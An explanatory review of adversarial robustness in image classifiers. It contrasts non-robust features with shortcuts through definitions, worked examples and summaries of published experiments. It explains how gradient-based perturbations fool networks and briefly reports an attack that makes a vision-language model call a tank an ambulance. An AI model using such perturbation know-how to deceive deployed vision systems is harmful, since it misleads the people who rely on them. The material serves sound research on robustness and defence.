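# Non-robust features and shortcuts: two different ways a useful pattern can fail an image classifier

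## How classifiers use patterns, and how test data can change

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "cow". Engineers collect many correctly labeled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes out rules for telling a panda from a gibbon. Classifiers built this way can be very accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but they also make mistakes that no person would make. Researchers have studied two kinds of these mistakes extensively.

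In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a picture of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network for image classification, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern computed from the network, which changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

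The second kind of mistake can happen without any tampering. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that seems to recognise cows well but fails when the cow is not on grass, for instance on a beach. Most photographs of cows include grass, so a classifier that detects grass and answers "cow" will usually be right.

Both classifiers used patterns that went with the label in their training pictures. The panda classifier failed because people with access to the network worked out which tiny changes to the picture would do the most damage, while the cow classifier failed because its picture came from an unusual place. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) point out in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, but anyone who uses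 a classifier in practice has to worry about both.

### What training rewards

The labelled pictures are the training data. ImageNet, a widely used collection, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier, or model, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss.

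During training, the model learns features. A feature is any function of the input whose value a classifier can use to predict the label. The furriness of the object in a picture is a feature if a function can compute it, and so is the strength of a faint stripe pattern that nobody has a word for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simplified classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and returns the sign of the total. Training can lower this model's loss by putting weight on any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not a person would use that feature or could even see it.

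Developers hold back a random part of the labelled data from training, then measure the model's accuracy on it to find out whether the model has learned anything general. This is called an in-distribution test because the test data comes from the same source as the training data. It can detect that a model has merely memorised its training pictures, but not that it uses a quirk of the source, because the held-back pictures have the same quirk.

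Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, planted such a quirk. JPEG compression, the usual way of storing photographs, leaves traces in the pixels that people mostly cannot see. The researchers defined 22 compression settings, assigned one at random to each ImageNet class, and recompressed the training pictures. They varied how often a picture got its own class's setting rather than a random one, and trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on each version of the training set. As the link between setting and class grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed by the same scheme. It fell on the original test pictures, though weak links did no noticeable harm. Accuracy on an in-distribution test would therefore have risen while the model was getting worse at recognising objects.

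Links like this also occur without anyone planting them. In a large collection of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because football photographers stand farther from their subjects. In ImageNet, the link between compression and class is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Still, a network trained on the original pictures identified compression settings better than one trained on pictures with random settings, so even a weak link seems to affect what a network learns.

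### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

The pattern on the panda is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to one input chosen to make a given model err. To define "small", researchers usually treat a picture as a list of numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these numbers. A norm measures the total size of a change to the list, and a budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed.

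Under the ℓ∞ norm (also called the max norm), only the largest single change counts, so an attacker may change every number by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can then make larger changes to a few numbers or smaller changes to many. (The ℓ1 norm, which matters less often, adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them.) A picture with only two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. The ℓ∞ limit allows every point in a square around it, and the ℓ2 limit allows every point in a disc.

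In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used a larger ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which lets every number move by two of the 255 brightness steps. Their larger ℓ2 budget was 0.5. On a 224-by-224 picture, an attacker could use all of that to move one number by half its range, or spread it evenly and move each number by about a third of a step. Neither norm models human sight very well. Nobody notices if the whole picture slides one pixel to the left, yet both norms can count this as a large change.

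Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose part of a model multiplies each of the image's n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Every change increases the total, which grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε at one brightness step, weights of size 0.01 and 150,528 values, the total grows by about 6. If the attacker instead chooses each direction at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the attack to work. Their method computes which direction raises the loss for each pixel value, then moves the value by ε in that direction.

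Newer and larger systems still have this problem. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on models that answer in text about an image. The attack makes one of them describe a picture of a military tank as an ambulance.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, turns the attack into a part of training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

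min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the parameters, x for a picture, y for its label, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed changes δ. In practice this is a loop. The inner step keeps the model fixed and looks for a change to the picture that raises the loss as much as possible, usually by taking several small steps uphill and pulling the picture back inside the limit whenever it strays out. The outer step keeps the altered picture fixed and updates the parameters to lower the loss on it. Then the loop starts again with new alterations, since the old ones were aimed at a model that no longer exists.

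Adversarial training works up to a point. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial and unaltered pictures in training, which reduced one type of network's error on adversarial pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error stayed at 86% to 90%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks. This was a good result in 2017, but the network still got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong.

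The loop penalizes the classifier for relying on any feature that a small chosen change can destroy or reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. The classifier can still use grass to recognize cows, because a change of two brightness steps does not turn a pasture into a beach. The cow in every altered picture is still standing on grass, so grass still predicts "cow".

### Shortcuts, and the stars and moons

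Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data and in test data from the same source, but not in other data where the rule people had in mind still holds. A clear example is a toy dataset on which Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right.

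At least three rules solve this task. A classifier can go by the object's shape, as a person would. It can also count white pixels, since a star has more of them, or go by the object's position. All three rules pass the in-distribution test because the held-back pictures follow the same layout, and no amount of extra data from that source would distinguish the rules.

A differently built test set does separate the three rules. If the experimenter gives the objects random sizes, the pixel-counting rule fails and the other two still work. If the objects appear in new positions, the location rule fails. Geirhos and colleagues' network had done very well until they tested it with objects in new positions, where it did no better than random guessing because it had learned location.

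Calling this a malfunction would be a little unfair, because nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended answer. The outcome also depends on how the network is built. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have used this particular shortcut.

With real photographs, the intended rule is harder to write down, and what counts as a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. If the task is to classify the bird, its body provides the core features (the ones that belong to the intended rule) and the water is a shortcut. If the task is to classify the habitat, the water provides the core features and the bird is the shortcut.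 According to the survey, models often use the shortcut when both kinds of feature are available because training tends to settle on whatever is easier to learn. Sometimes the core features are also noisier than the shortcut, which makes the shortcut the better predictor on the data at hand.

Even large models that handle both images and text may rely on backgrounds when the object is missing or ambiguous, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

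### Kinds of changed test data

A distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training data and the source of the test data. The important differences between shifts are what changes and who or what chooses the change.

| Kind of test data | What changes | Who or what chooses the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Pixel values, by tiny amounts | An attacker, who aims at one particular model |
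| Corruption | Image quality, through noise, blur, fog and the like | The designers of the test, without regard to the model |
| Reproduced test set | The individual photographs, while the collection procedure stays as close to the original as possible | Nobody on purpose; small differences in collecting and labelling |
| Other natural collections | Setting, viewpoint, style or medium | The collectors, through where and how they look for pictures |
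| Correlation-breaking shift | The link between a shortcut and the label | An experimenter, who decides which link to break |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish corruptions, which test a classifier's average-case performance, from adversarial perturbations, which test its worst-case performance. Their ImageNet-C benchmark tests every model on the same 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. A heavy corruption is easy to see and may change the image far more than the limit set on an adversarial perturbation would allow, but it isn't designed to make the classifier fail.

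A reproduced test set can differ from the original even when researchers follow the original procedure closely. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) took pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the ImageNet team had used, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels with the same instructions. They still found the original distribution "astonishingly hard" to replicate. The distribution depends a good deal on which pictures pass the label check.

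Other natural collections do not try to match the original. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual viewpoints and in unusual rotations. ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced, has 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, cartoons, toys and tattoos. A few collections are hard to place in the table because their images are unedited, but a model's errors help determine which images count. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. In one kind of video test, which Taori and colleagues include among the natural shifts, each classifier is scored on its worst frame from a group of near-identical ones.

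To create correlation-breaking shifts, researchers most often change the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, including pictures of other classes. A gentler method is to use photographs taken in a different place. The dataset in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) comes from twenty wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot, so the background is new whenever the test pictures come from a camera that was not used in training.

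A classifier's reliance on features that fail under adversarial perturbation may predict how badly it will do on the other four kinds of data. The same training pressure leads classifiers to use both non-robust features and shortcuts, and Moayeri and colleagues report that the few earlier works to consider the two together mostly blamed adversarial vulnerability on shortcuts. If that is right, a model that resists attack should also do better when a shortcut fails, as with a cow on a beach. Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better on changed data, so a fair comparison has to allow for this by using a measure called effective robustness.

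As the table shows, each kind of test makes a different set of features unreliable and may leave the rest intact. A new background can leave the fine texture of a cow's hide unchanged, and an attacker who changes brightness by two steps leaves the pasture in place. A model could therefore rely heavily on features that a tiny chosen change would ruin and still do well on photographs from a new source, as long as those features keep their relation to the label there.

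## What separates a non-robust feature from a shortcut

Non-robust features and shortcuts stop predicting the label under different conditions. Their definitions, written as formulas, show that a feature can be non-robust, a shortcut, both or neither.

### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. They write f(x) for a feature's value on a picture x, and they shift and rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, since otherwise anyone could make a feature look ten times as strong by multiplying it by ten. The feature is useful if

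E[y·f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over labelled pictures from the source. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a positive average means that the feature tends to point towards the correct label. The feature is robustly useful if

E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature is robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays positive even when an attacker picks, for each picture, the allowed change δ that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong label. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a robust feature, which equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the attacker can change it by at most 0.1, y·f(x + δ) never drops below 0.9.

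Researchers still use these definitions, with small variations. Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker target one feature at a time, whereas a real attacker targets the whole classifier. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, apply the change that most raises the classifier's loss and call a feature non-robust if it is then associated with a different class. A successful attack does not prove that the classifier was using a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for altered pictures that exploit a weakness in one particular set of parameters and no useful feature.

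For shortcuts there is no standard formula. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, point out that the field lacks a unified formal definition, and one of the three usages they list simply equates shortcuts with adversarially brittle features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, likewise call a picture "spurious" when a standard model labels it correctly and an adversarially trained one does not. The description by Geirhos and colleagues, of a feature that works on in-distribution tests and fails on data from elsewhere, keeps the two ideas apart and is easy to write in the same notation. Let P be the source of the training data, and let Q be another source in which the intended rule still gives the right label. A feature is a shortcut if

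E_P[y·f(x)] > 0 and E_Q[y·f(x)] ≤ 0.

For a core feature, the average stays positive under Q as well.

In the condition for robustness, the labelled pictures all come from P, and the attacker only edits each one slightly. The condition for a shortcut uses unedited pictures from Q, where x and y have a different joint distribution, meaning that combinations of picture and label occur in different proportions. For example, cows on beaches are rare under P and may be common under Q.

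Neither property therefore implies the other. A feature can satisfy the robustness condition and still be useless at another hospital, because that condition doesn't involve Q. The shortcut condition doesn't involve small edits, so a feature that goes with the label at every source can still fail when someone slightly changes the pixels. Mouton and colleagues make this last point about medical images.

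Taken literally, the definition of a shortcut also covers every non-robust feature. Suppose an attacker alters every picture from P and publishes the results with their correct labels. This collection is also a source of labelled pictures, and the intended rule still holds in it, so non-robust features count as shortcuts relative to it. This may be one reason why people confuse the two ideas. To keep them apart, Q must be limited to sources whose pictures nobody has altered with a particular model in mind, such as another camera or another country.

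### Four combinations

| | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The shape of the object | The background, such as grass behind a cow |
| Non-robust | A faint texture that goes with the class everywhere | A faint trace left by the scanner at one hospital |

Shortcuts other than backgrounds can also be robust. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. The token is plainly visible, and an attacker who can change each pixel by only a couple of brightness steps could hardly erase it.

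Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, found many other shortcuts that are robust. They took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and examined the outputs of its second-to-last layer, which the network adds up with different weights to score each class. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five outputs that contributed most. Online workers saw the images that activated each output most strongly, with the important regions highlighted, and judged whether the output responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 outputs responded to something other than the main object, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such output.

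Singla and Feizi chose classes with especially high or low accuracy rather than a random sample. The workers judged what each feature looked like, not whether it fails on new data. Still, about one in seven of the most important features in a network trained to resist attack related to the object's surroundings.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests details like a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers as examples of non-robust core features. These details are small and highly predictive, and an attacker could exploit them easily. They are also part of the animal, so they should still appear with it in photographs from a new source.

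The scanner trace is a hypothetical, invisible version of the metal token. The JPEG traces that Stojnić and colleagues planted in ImageNet are close to a real example. They belong in the same cell of the table if a small attack can forge them, which seems likely.

Springer and colleagues divide features into three types: robust features, non-robust features tied to the same patterns as robust ones, and non-robust features that respond to artefacts of the dataset. This scheme has no separate category for grass or the metal token, which are robust but still mislead a classifier on images from a new source.

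### A worked example

The four combinations behave very differently in a small calculation. It adapts a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), in which a "picture" is a list of numbers. Each number here has a part that carries information about the label, plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ = 1. The classifier uses one feature and outputs +1 if that feature is positive and −1 if it is negative. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, so it can change every number by up to 0.2.

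Suppose the object's shape is a single number with mean 3y, which is 3 for one class and −3 for the other. The classifier is wrong only when noise pushes the number past zero, which is three standard deviations from the mean, so it is right 99.87% of the time. The attacker can reduce that distance to 2.8 standard deviations, which lowers accuracy to 99.74%.

The faint texture is spread over 900 numbers, each with a mean of only 0.1y. Each number alone is nearly useless, with the right sign only about 54% of the time. But the classifier uses their average, in which the noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 1/30. A mean of 0.1 is therefore again three standard deviations from zero, and accuracy is again 99.87%. The attacker's changes do not cancel, so moving every number by 0.2 turns the mean from 0.1y into −0.1y and lowers accuracy to 0.13%.

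The background is a single number with mean 3 or −3, whose sign agrees with the label y in 95% of pictures. A classifier that relies on it is right 94.9% of the time, and 94.8% of the time under attack. On pictures from a new source, where the background agrees with the label only half the time, its accuracy is 50%.

In the training data, the scanner trace looks exactly like the faint texture. At the new source, its correlation with the label is reversed, as might happen if one hospital reserves a scanner model for its sickest patients and another uses the same model for routine check-ups. Accuracy there is 0.13%, even without an attacker.

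| Feature | Ordinary test | ℓ∞ attack of 0.2 | New source, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 99.87% | 99.74% | 99.87% |
| Faint texture | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Background | 94.9% | 94.8% | 50% |
| Scanner trace | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.13% |

The faint texture and the scanner trace have the same results in the first two columns, and would on any other data from P, attacked or not. Telling them apart requires either data from Q or outside knowledge of where the pattern comes from. Even a careful measurement of a classifier's adversarial robustness cannot alone show which of the two it has learned.

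A pattern can also fail only partially at a new source. If the background agrees with the label in 70% of the new pictures, accuracy drops from 94.9% to 69.9%. The average of y·f(x) over those pictures is still positive, so the background does not count as a shortcut under the strict definition, even though the classifier is much less accurate.

Real classifiers use many features at once. One that combines the shape and the faint texture with the best possible weights makes about one mistake in 90,000 ordinary pictures, far fewer than with either feature alone, so training rewards using both. Under the attack of 0.2, this classifier is right 44% of the time. If the faint texture is a scanner trace that reverses at a new hospital, the classifier is right 50% of the time there. The two scores are similar, but the first requires an attacker who knows the weights, while the second requires only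 a change of hospital.

In the original model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong number is +1 or −1 before any attack, and in their main example it agrees with the label 95% of the time. They prove that in this case a classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy is right on at most 19% of attacked pictures if the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse the weak numbers. They rightly call the strong number a robust feature, but nothing in the model determines whether it stands for a shape or a background. The background in the worked example also agrees with the label 95% of the time.

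### "Non-robust" depends on the allowed changes

The faint texture is non-robust against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. With a budget of 0.05 it would be robust, because the classifier would still be right 93.3% of the time. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines non-robustness relative to the attacker's budget. An input value is non-robust when the absolute value of its mean is no larger than the budget. By that definition, even the shape is non-robust at a budget of 3.

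The choice of norm matters as well. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers features that are weighted sums of the input values and shows that their robust usefulness is

E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖*/s,

which is ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with the budget ε. Here a is the list of weights, s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before rescaling, and ‖a‖* measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, it adds up the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an ℓ1 budget it is the largest absolute weight.

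The shape and the faint texture both start with a usefulness of 0.95. Their penalties per unit of budget are as follows.

| Attacker's norm | Shape | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.32 | 9.49 |
| ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

An ℓ2 attack of a given size therefore hurts the two features equally. Both classifiers drop to 97.7% accuracy at size 1 and to 0.13% at size 6. The ℓ∞ attack did much more damage to the texture because changing each of 900 numbers by 0.2 adds up to an ℓ2 change of 0.2 × √900 = 6, whereas the same budget moves the shape by only 0.2. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 6 hurts the shape more, reducing its accuracy to 0.13% and the texture's only to 99.74%.

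In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) discovered this reversal in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. They proved that no classifier in that model can average better than 50% accuracy over an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack of suitable sizes. They found nearly the same conflict between ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the one strong number among the weak ones. The conflict was milder on real pictures, where networks trained against several kinds of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher on each kind than networks trained against that kind alone.

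Random noise does not hurt the faint texture more than the shape either. If we add noise with standard deviation 3 to every number, the total standard deviation of each number becomes √10, or about 3.16, so the shape is 0.95 standard deviations from zero. The texture's average is also 0.95 standard deviations from zero, because averaging reduces the new noise by the same factor as the old. Accuracy drops to about 83% for both. This noise is much larger than the attacker's change of 0.2, yet it reduces the texture's accuracy far less.

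Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result for two classes with normally distributed data. They trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the data's natural one, which is in units of the data's own spread. In the worked example, the noise is equally strong in every direction, so the ℓ2 norm matches the data and the texture is no more fragile than the shape. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which does not match, the texture becomes non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples depend partly on people, who choose which changes count as small. Engstrom and colleagues accept that these norms allow only a very small part of the changes a classifier should withstand.

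### "Shortcut" depends on the shift and on the intended rule

Whether the metal token is a shortcut depends on Q and on the task. It is a shortcut if Q is X-rays from a hospital with different tokens, but not if Q is next month's X-rays from the same hospitals, where it still helps to predict pneumonia. If the task is to sort the scans by hospital, the token is a core feature. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations about it.

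Researchers do not always agree on which patterns are shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives an otter's fur as an example of a core feature, because it is part of the animal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) counts texture among the common shortcuts, because people classify solid objects by shape. Its example is a hairless cat, whose wrinkly skin looks more like an elephant's. Both views seem reasonable. Fur will go with otters in nearly any new collection of photographs, so the pattern would fail only under an unusual Q.

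Researchers often specify Q using groups. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) defines a group as a label paired with a spurious attribute, such as a waterbird in front of water. If a test set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background, the background agrees with the label half the time, as in the worked example.

Some definitions don't use Q. Singla and Feizi call a feature spurious if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it, so a background would count as spurious even if it never caused a classifier to make a mistake. Hermann and colleagues compare two features in the training data and call one a shortcut if it predicts the label less well but is easier for the model to extract. They found that a network may still rely more on the shortcut. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour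 of the circle, which was larger, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

Li and colleagues define a shortcut relative to a particular model and a rival feature. In their coloured handwritten digits, colour and the digit itself can both predict the label. A model that wrongly relies on colour will give different labels to many pairs of pictures that have the same digit class but different colours. They compare these errors with the model's errors on pairs that share a colour but differ in digit class. Colour is a shortcut relative to the digit if it misleads the model more than the digit does.

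This definition makes shortcuts very common. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, a shortcut exists for any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the model gives both answers, its own output, treated as a feature, meets the definition. Such a broad definition is useful for studying how models come to rely on shortcuts during training, but it cannot be used to predict which new source will cause problems.

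### Features inside a trained network

The worked example keeps every feature separate, but a single internal feature of a trained network may combine several of the four types. Goh shows that such mixtures are a problem even for the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Adding 900 numbers of pure noise, each multiplied by 1/30, to the shape from the worked example gives a sum that predicts the label correctly 98.3% of the time, but only 1.2% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack of 0.2. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although all its information about the label comes from the shape. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this and that a more precise one is needed, but they argue that such mixtures could not explain their experiment with relabelled pictures.

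Springer and colleagues looked for mixing between robust and non-robust features in real networks. They trained a classifier on relabelled pictures in which only non-robust features could help. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network, so that only robust features carried information about the label. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the classifier should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it was right 21% to 23% of the time. Some robust information might have leaked into the relabelled pictures, so they also trained a control classifier on pictures whose robust features pointed to the wrong label. It scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, not much above chance, but 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%.

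Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns as robust features do. This makes those non-robust features easier to explain, but it does not make them core features. Singla and Feizi found that a network's robust features include backgrounds and neighbouring objects, so in a photo of a cow on grass, a non-robust feature could respond to the fine texture of either the cow or the grass.

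## Non-robust features on ordinary test images

The definition of a useful non-robust feature doesn't show whether real photographs contain many such features, whether networks learn them, or how much accuracy they add on new, unaltered images.

The accuracy lost in adversarial training suggests that non-robust features contribute a fair amount to accuracy on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 90.8% for an adversarially trained one. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues list accuracies of 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50 and 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8% for versions trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, 1 and 3. Accuracy falls further as training discourages non-robust features more strongly. This evidence is indirect, because some of the loss may come from the harder pictures that adversarial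 training gives the network to fit.

### Learning from relabelled pictures

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of non-robust features more directly. They began with a standard ResNet-50 and its training pictures. For each picture, they picked a target class and changed the picture slightly, over 100 small steps, so that the network would give it the target label. They limited the ℓ2 size of the change to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a part of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird". They then relabeled each changed picture with its target class, so a picture that still plainly showed a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on untouched pictures with correct labels.

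The target labels were either random or fixed. With random targets, the visible object has almost no relation to the new label. With fixed targets, each class gets the label of the next class in the list, so that all dogs are labeled as cats. The visible object then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learns this rule will be wrong on the ordinary test set.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
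|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The ImageNet scores are harder to judge because the nine classes are very uneven, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 original classes in them. If the test pictures have the same proportions, a program that always answers "dog" is right about 58% of the time. But the new networks' training labels did not favour "dog", because random targets make every label equally common and fixed targets move the dogs' large share to another label.

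The fixed-target result is the more surprising of the two. A network that had learned only the visible objects would give each test picture the next label in the list and score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave 43.7% of the test pictures the correct label and only 16.2% the next label. Both the objects and the faint changes had predicted its training labels, and it relied more on the faint changes.

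Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with an adversarially trained network in the first step. Such a network is less sensitive to faint patterns, so changes aimed at it should add few useful non-robust features. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed version, the new network gave 65.5% of the test pictures the label after the correct one in the list, so it had mostly learned the visible objects. The main result held up when *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a standard network. Accuracy was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

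The experiment therefore gives good evidence that non-robust features predict the label on new pictures from the training source. All the useful patterns that the new network learned from the changes were ones that a small change can create, and they worked on unaltered pictures. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on these features, because the new network had little else to learn from, or only objects that pointed to the wrong label.

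Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unmodified pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace treats the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. That seems right, but the experiment is still evidence for non-robust features. In an unaltered picture, the features that led a model to the wrong label can be of any kind, including ones that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues instead chose the label first and then changed the picture to make the network predict it, within a limit too small to change what a person sees.

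But a change that fools a network need not contain anything useful. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed changes that fool one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others that differ only in their random starting values. These changes almost always worked on the target network, but they made a freshly trained network predict the same wrong label only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks of the same size. Nakkiran then ran the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of change. The network trained on ordinary attacks reached 33.2% accuracy on the test set, and the one trained on the new changes reached 2.8%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features.

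*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measured how often successful attacks on one CIFAR-10 network also changed the outputs of four retrained copies. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks barely changed the copies' outputs. At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect.

The relabelled-data experiment cannot show that non-robust features work on images from any other source. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the new network could have learned either the faint texture of the worked example, which goes with the class everywhere, or the scanner trace, which reverses at a new hospital. Ilyas and colleagues ran one test on outside data, using a reproduced test set called CIFAR-10.1. The random-target network was right 55% of the time and the fixed-target network 44%, so at least some of what they had learned carried over. But CIFAR-10.1 closely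 imitates the original collection and probably shares most of its quirks. Mouton and colleagues have since found useful non-robust features in medical images too.

### Pictures that only one of two models gets right

A feature that helps a classifier on average can still cause errors on particular images. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features often do this on ordinary photographs. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, using the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set as test images. They sorted the images by which networks labelled them correctly, then removed fine detail from the images and checked how the standard network did.

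| Correct on the original image | Images | Share | Standard network's accuracy without fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 33,071 | 66.1% | 85.1% (cutoff 50) |
| Standard network only | 5,002 | 10.0% | 23.7% (cutoff 30) |
| Adversarially trained network only | 2,140 | 4.3% | 31.8% (cutoff 50) |
| Neither network | 9,787 | 19.6% | Not reported |

The adversarially trained network is less accurate overall, but it correctly classifies 2,140 images that the standard network gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues call these images the Jammed Set. They suggest that non-robust features in these images point to a wrong class and override the visible object. They call these features "natural jammers" because nobody added them to the images. The adversarially trained network is less sensitive to non-robust features, so it can still classify the image by the object.

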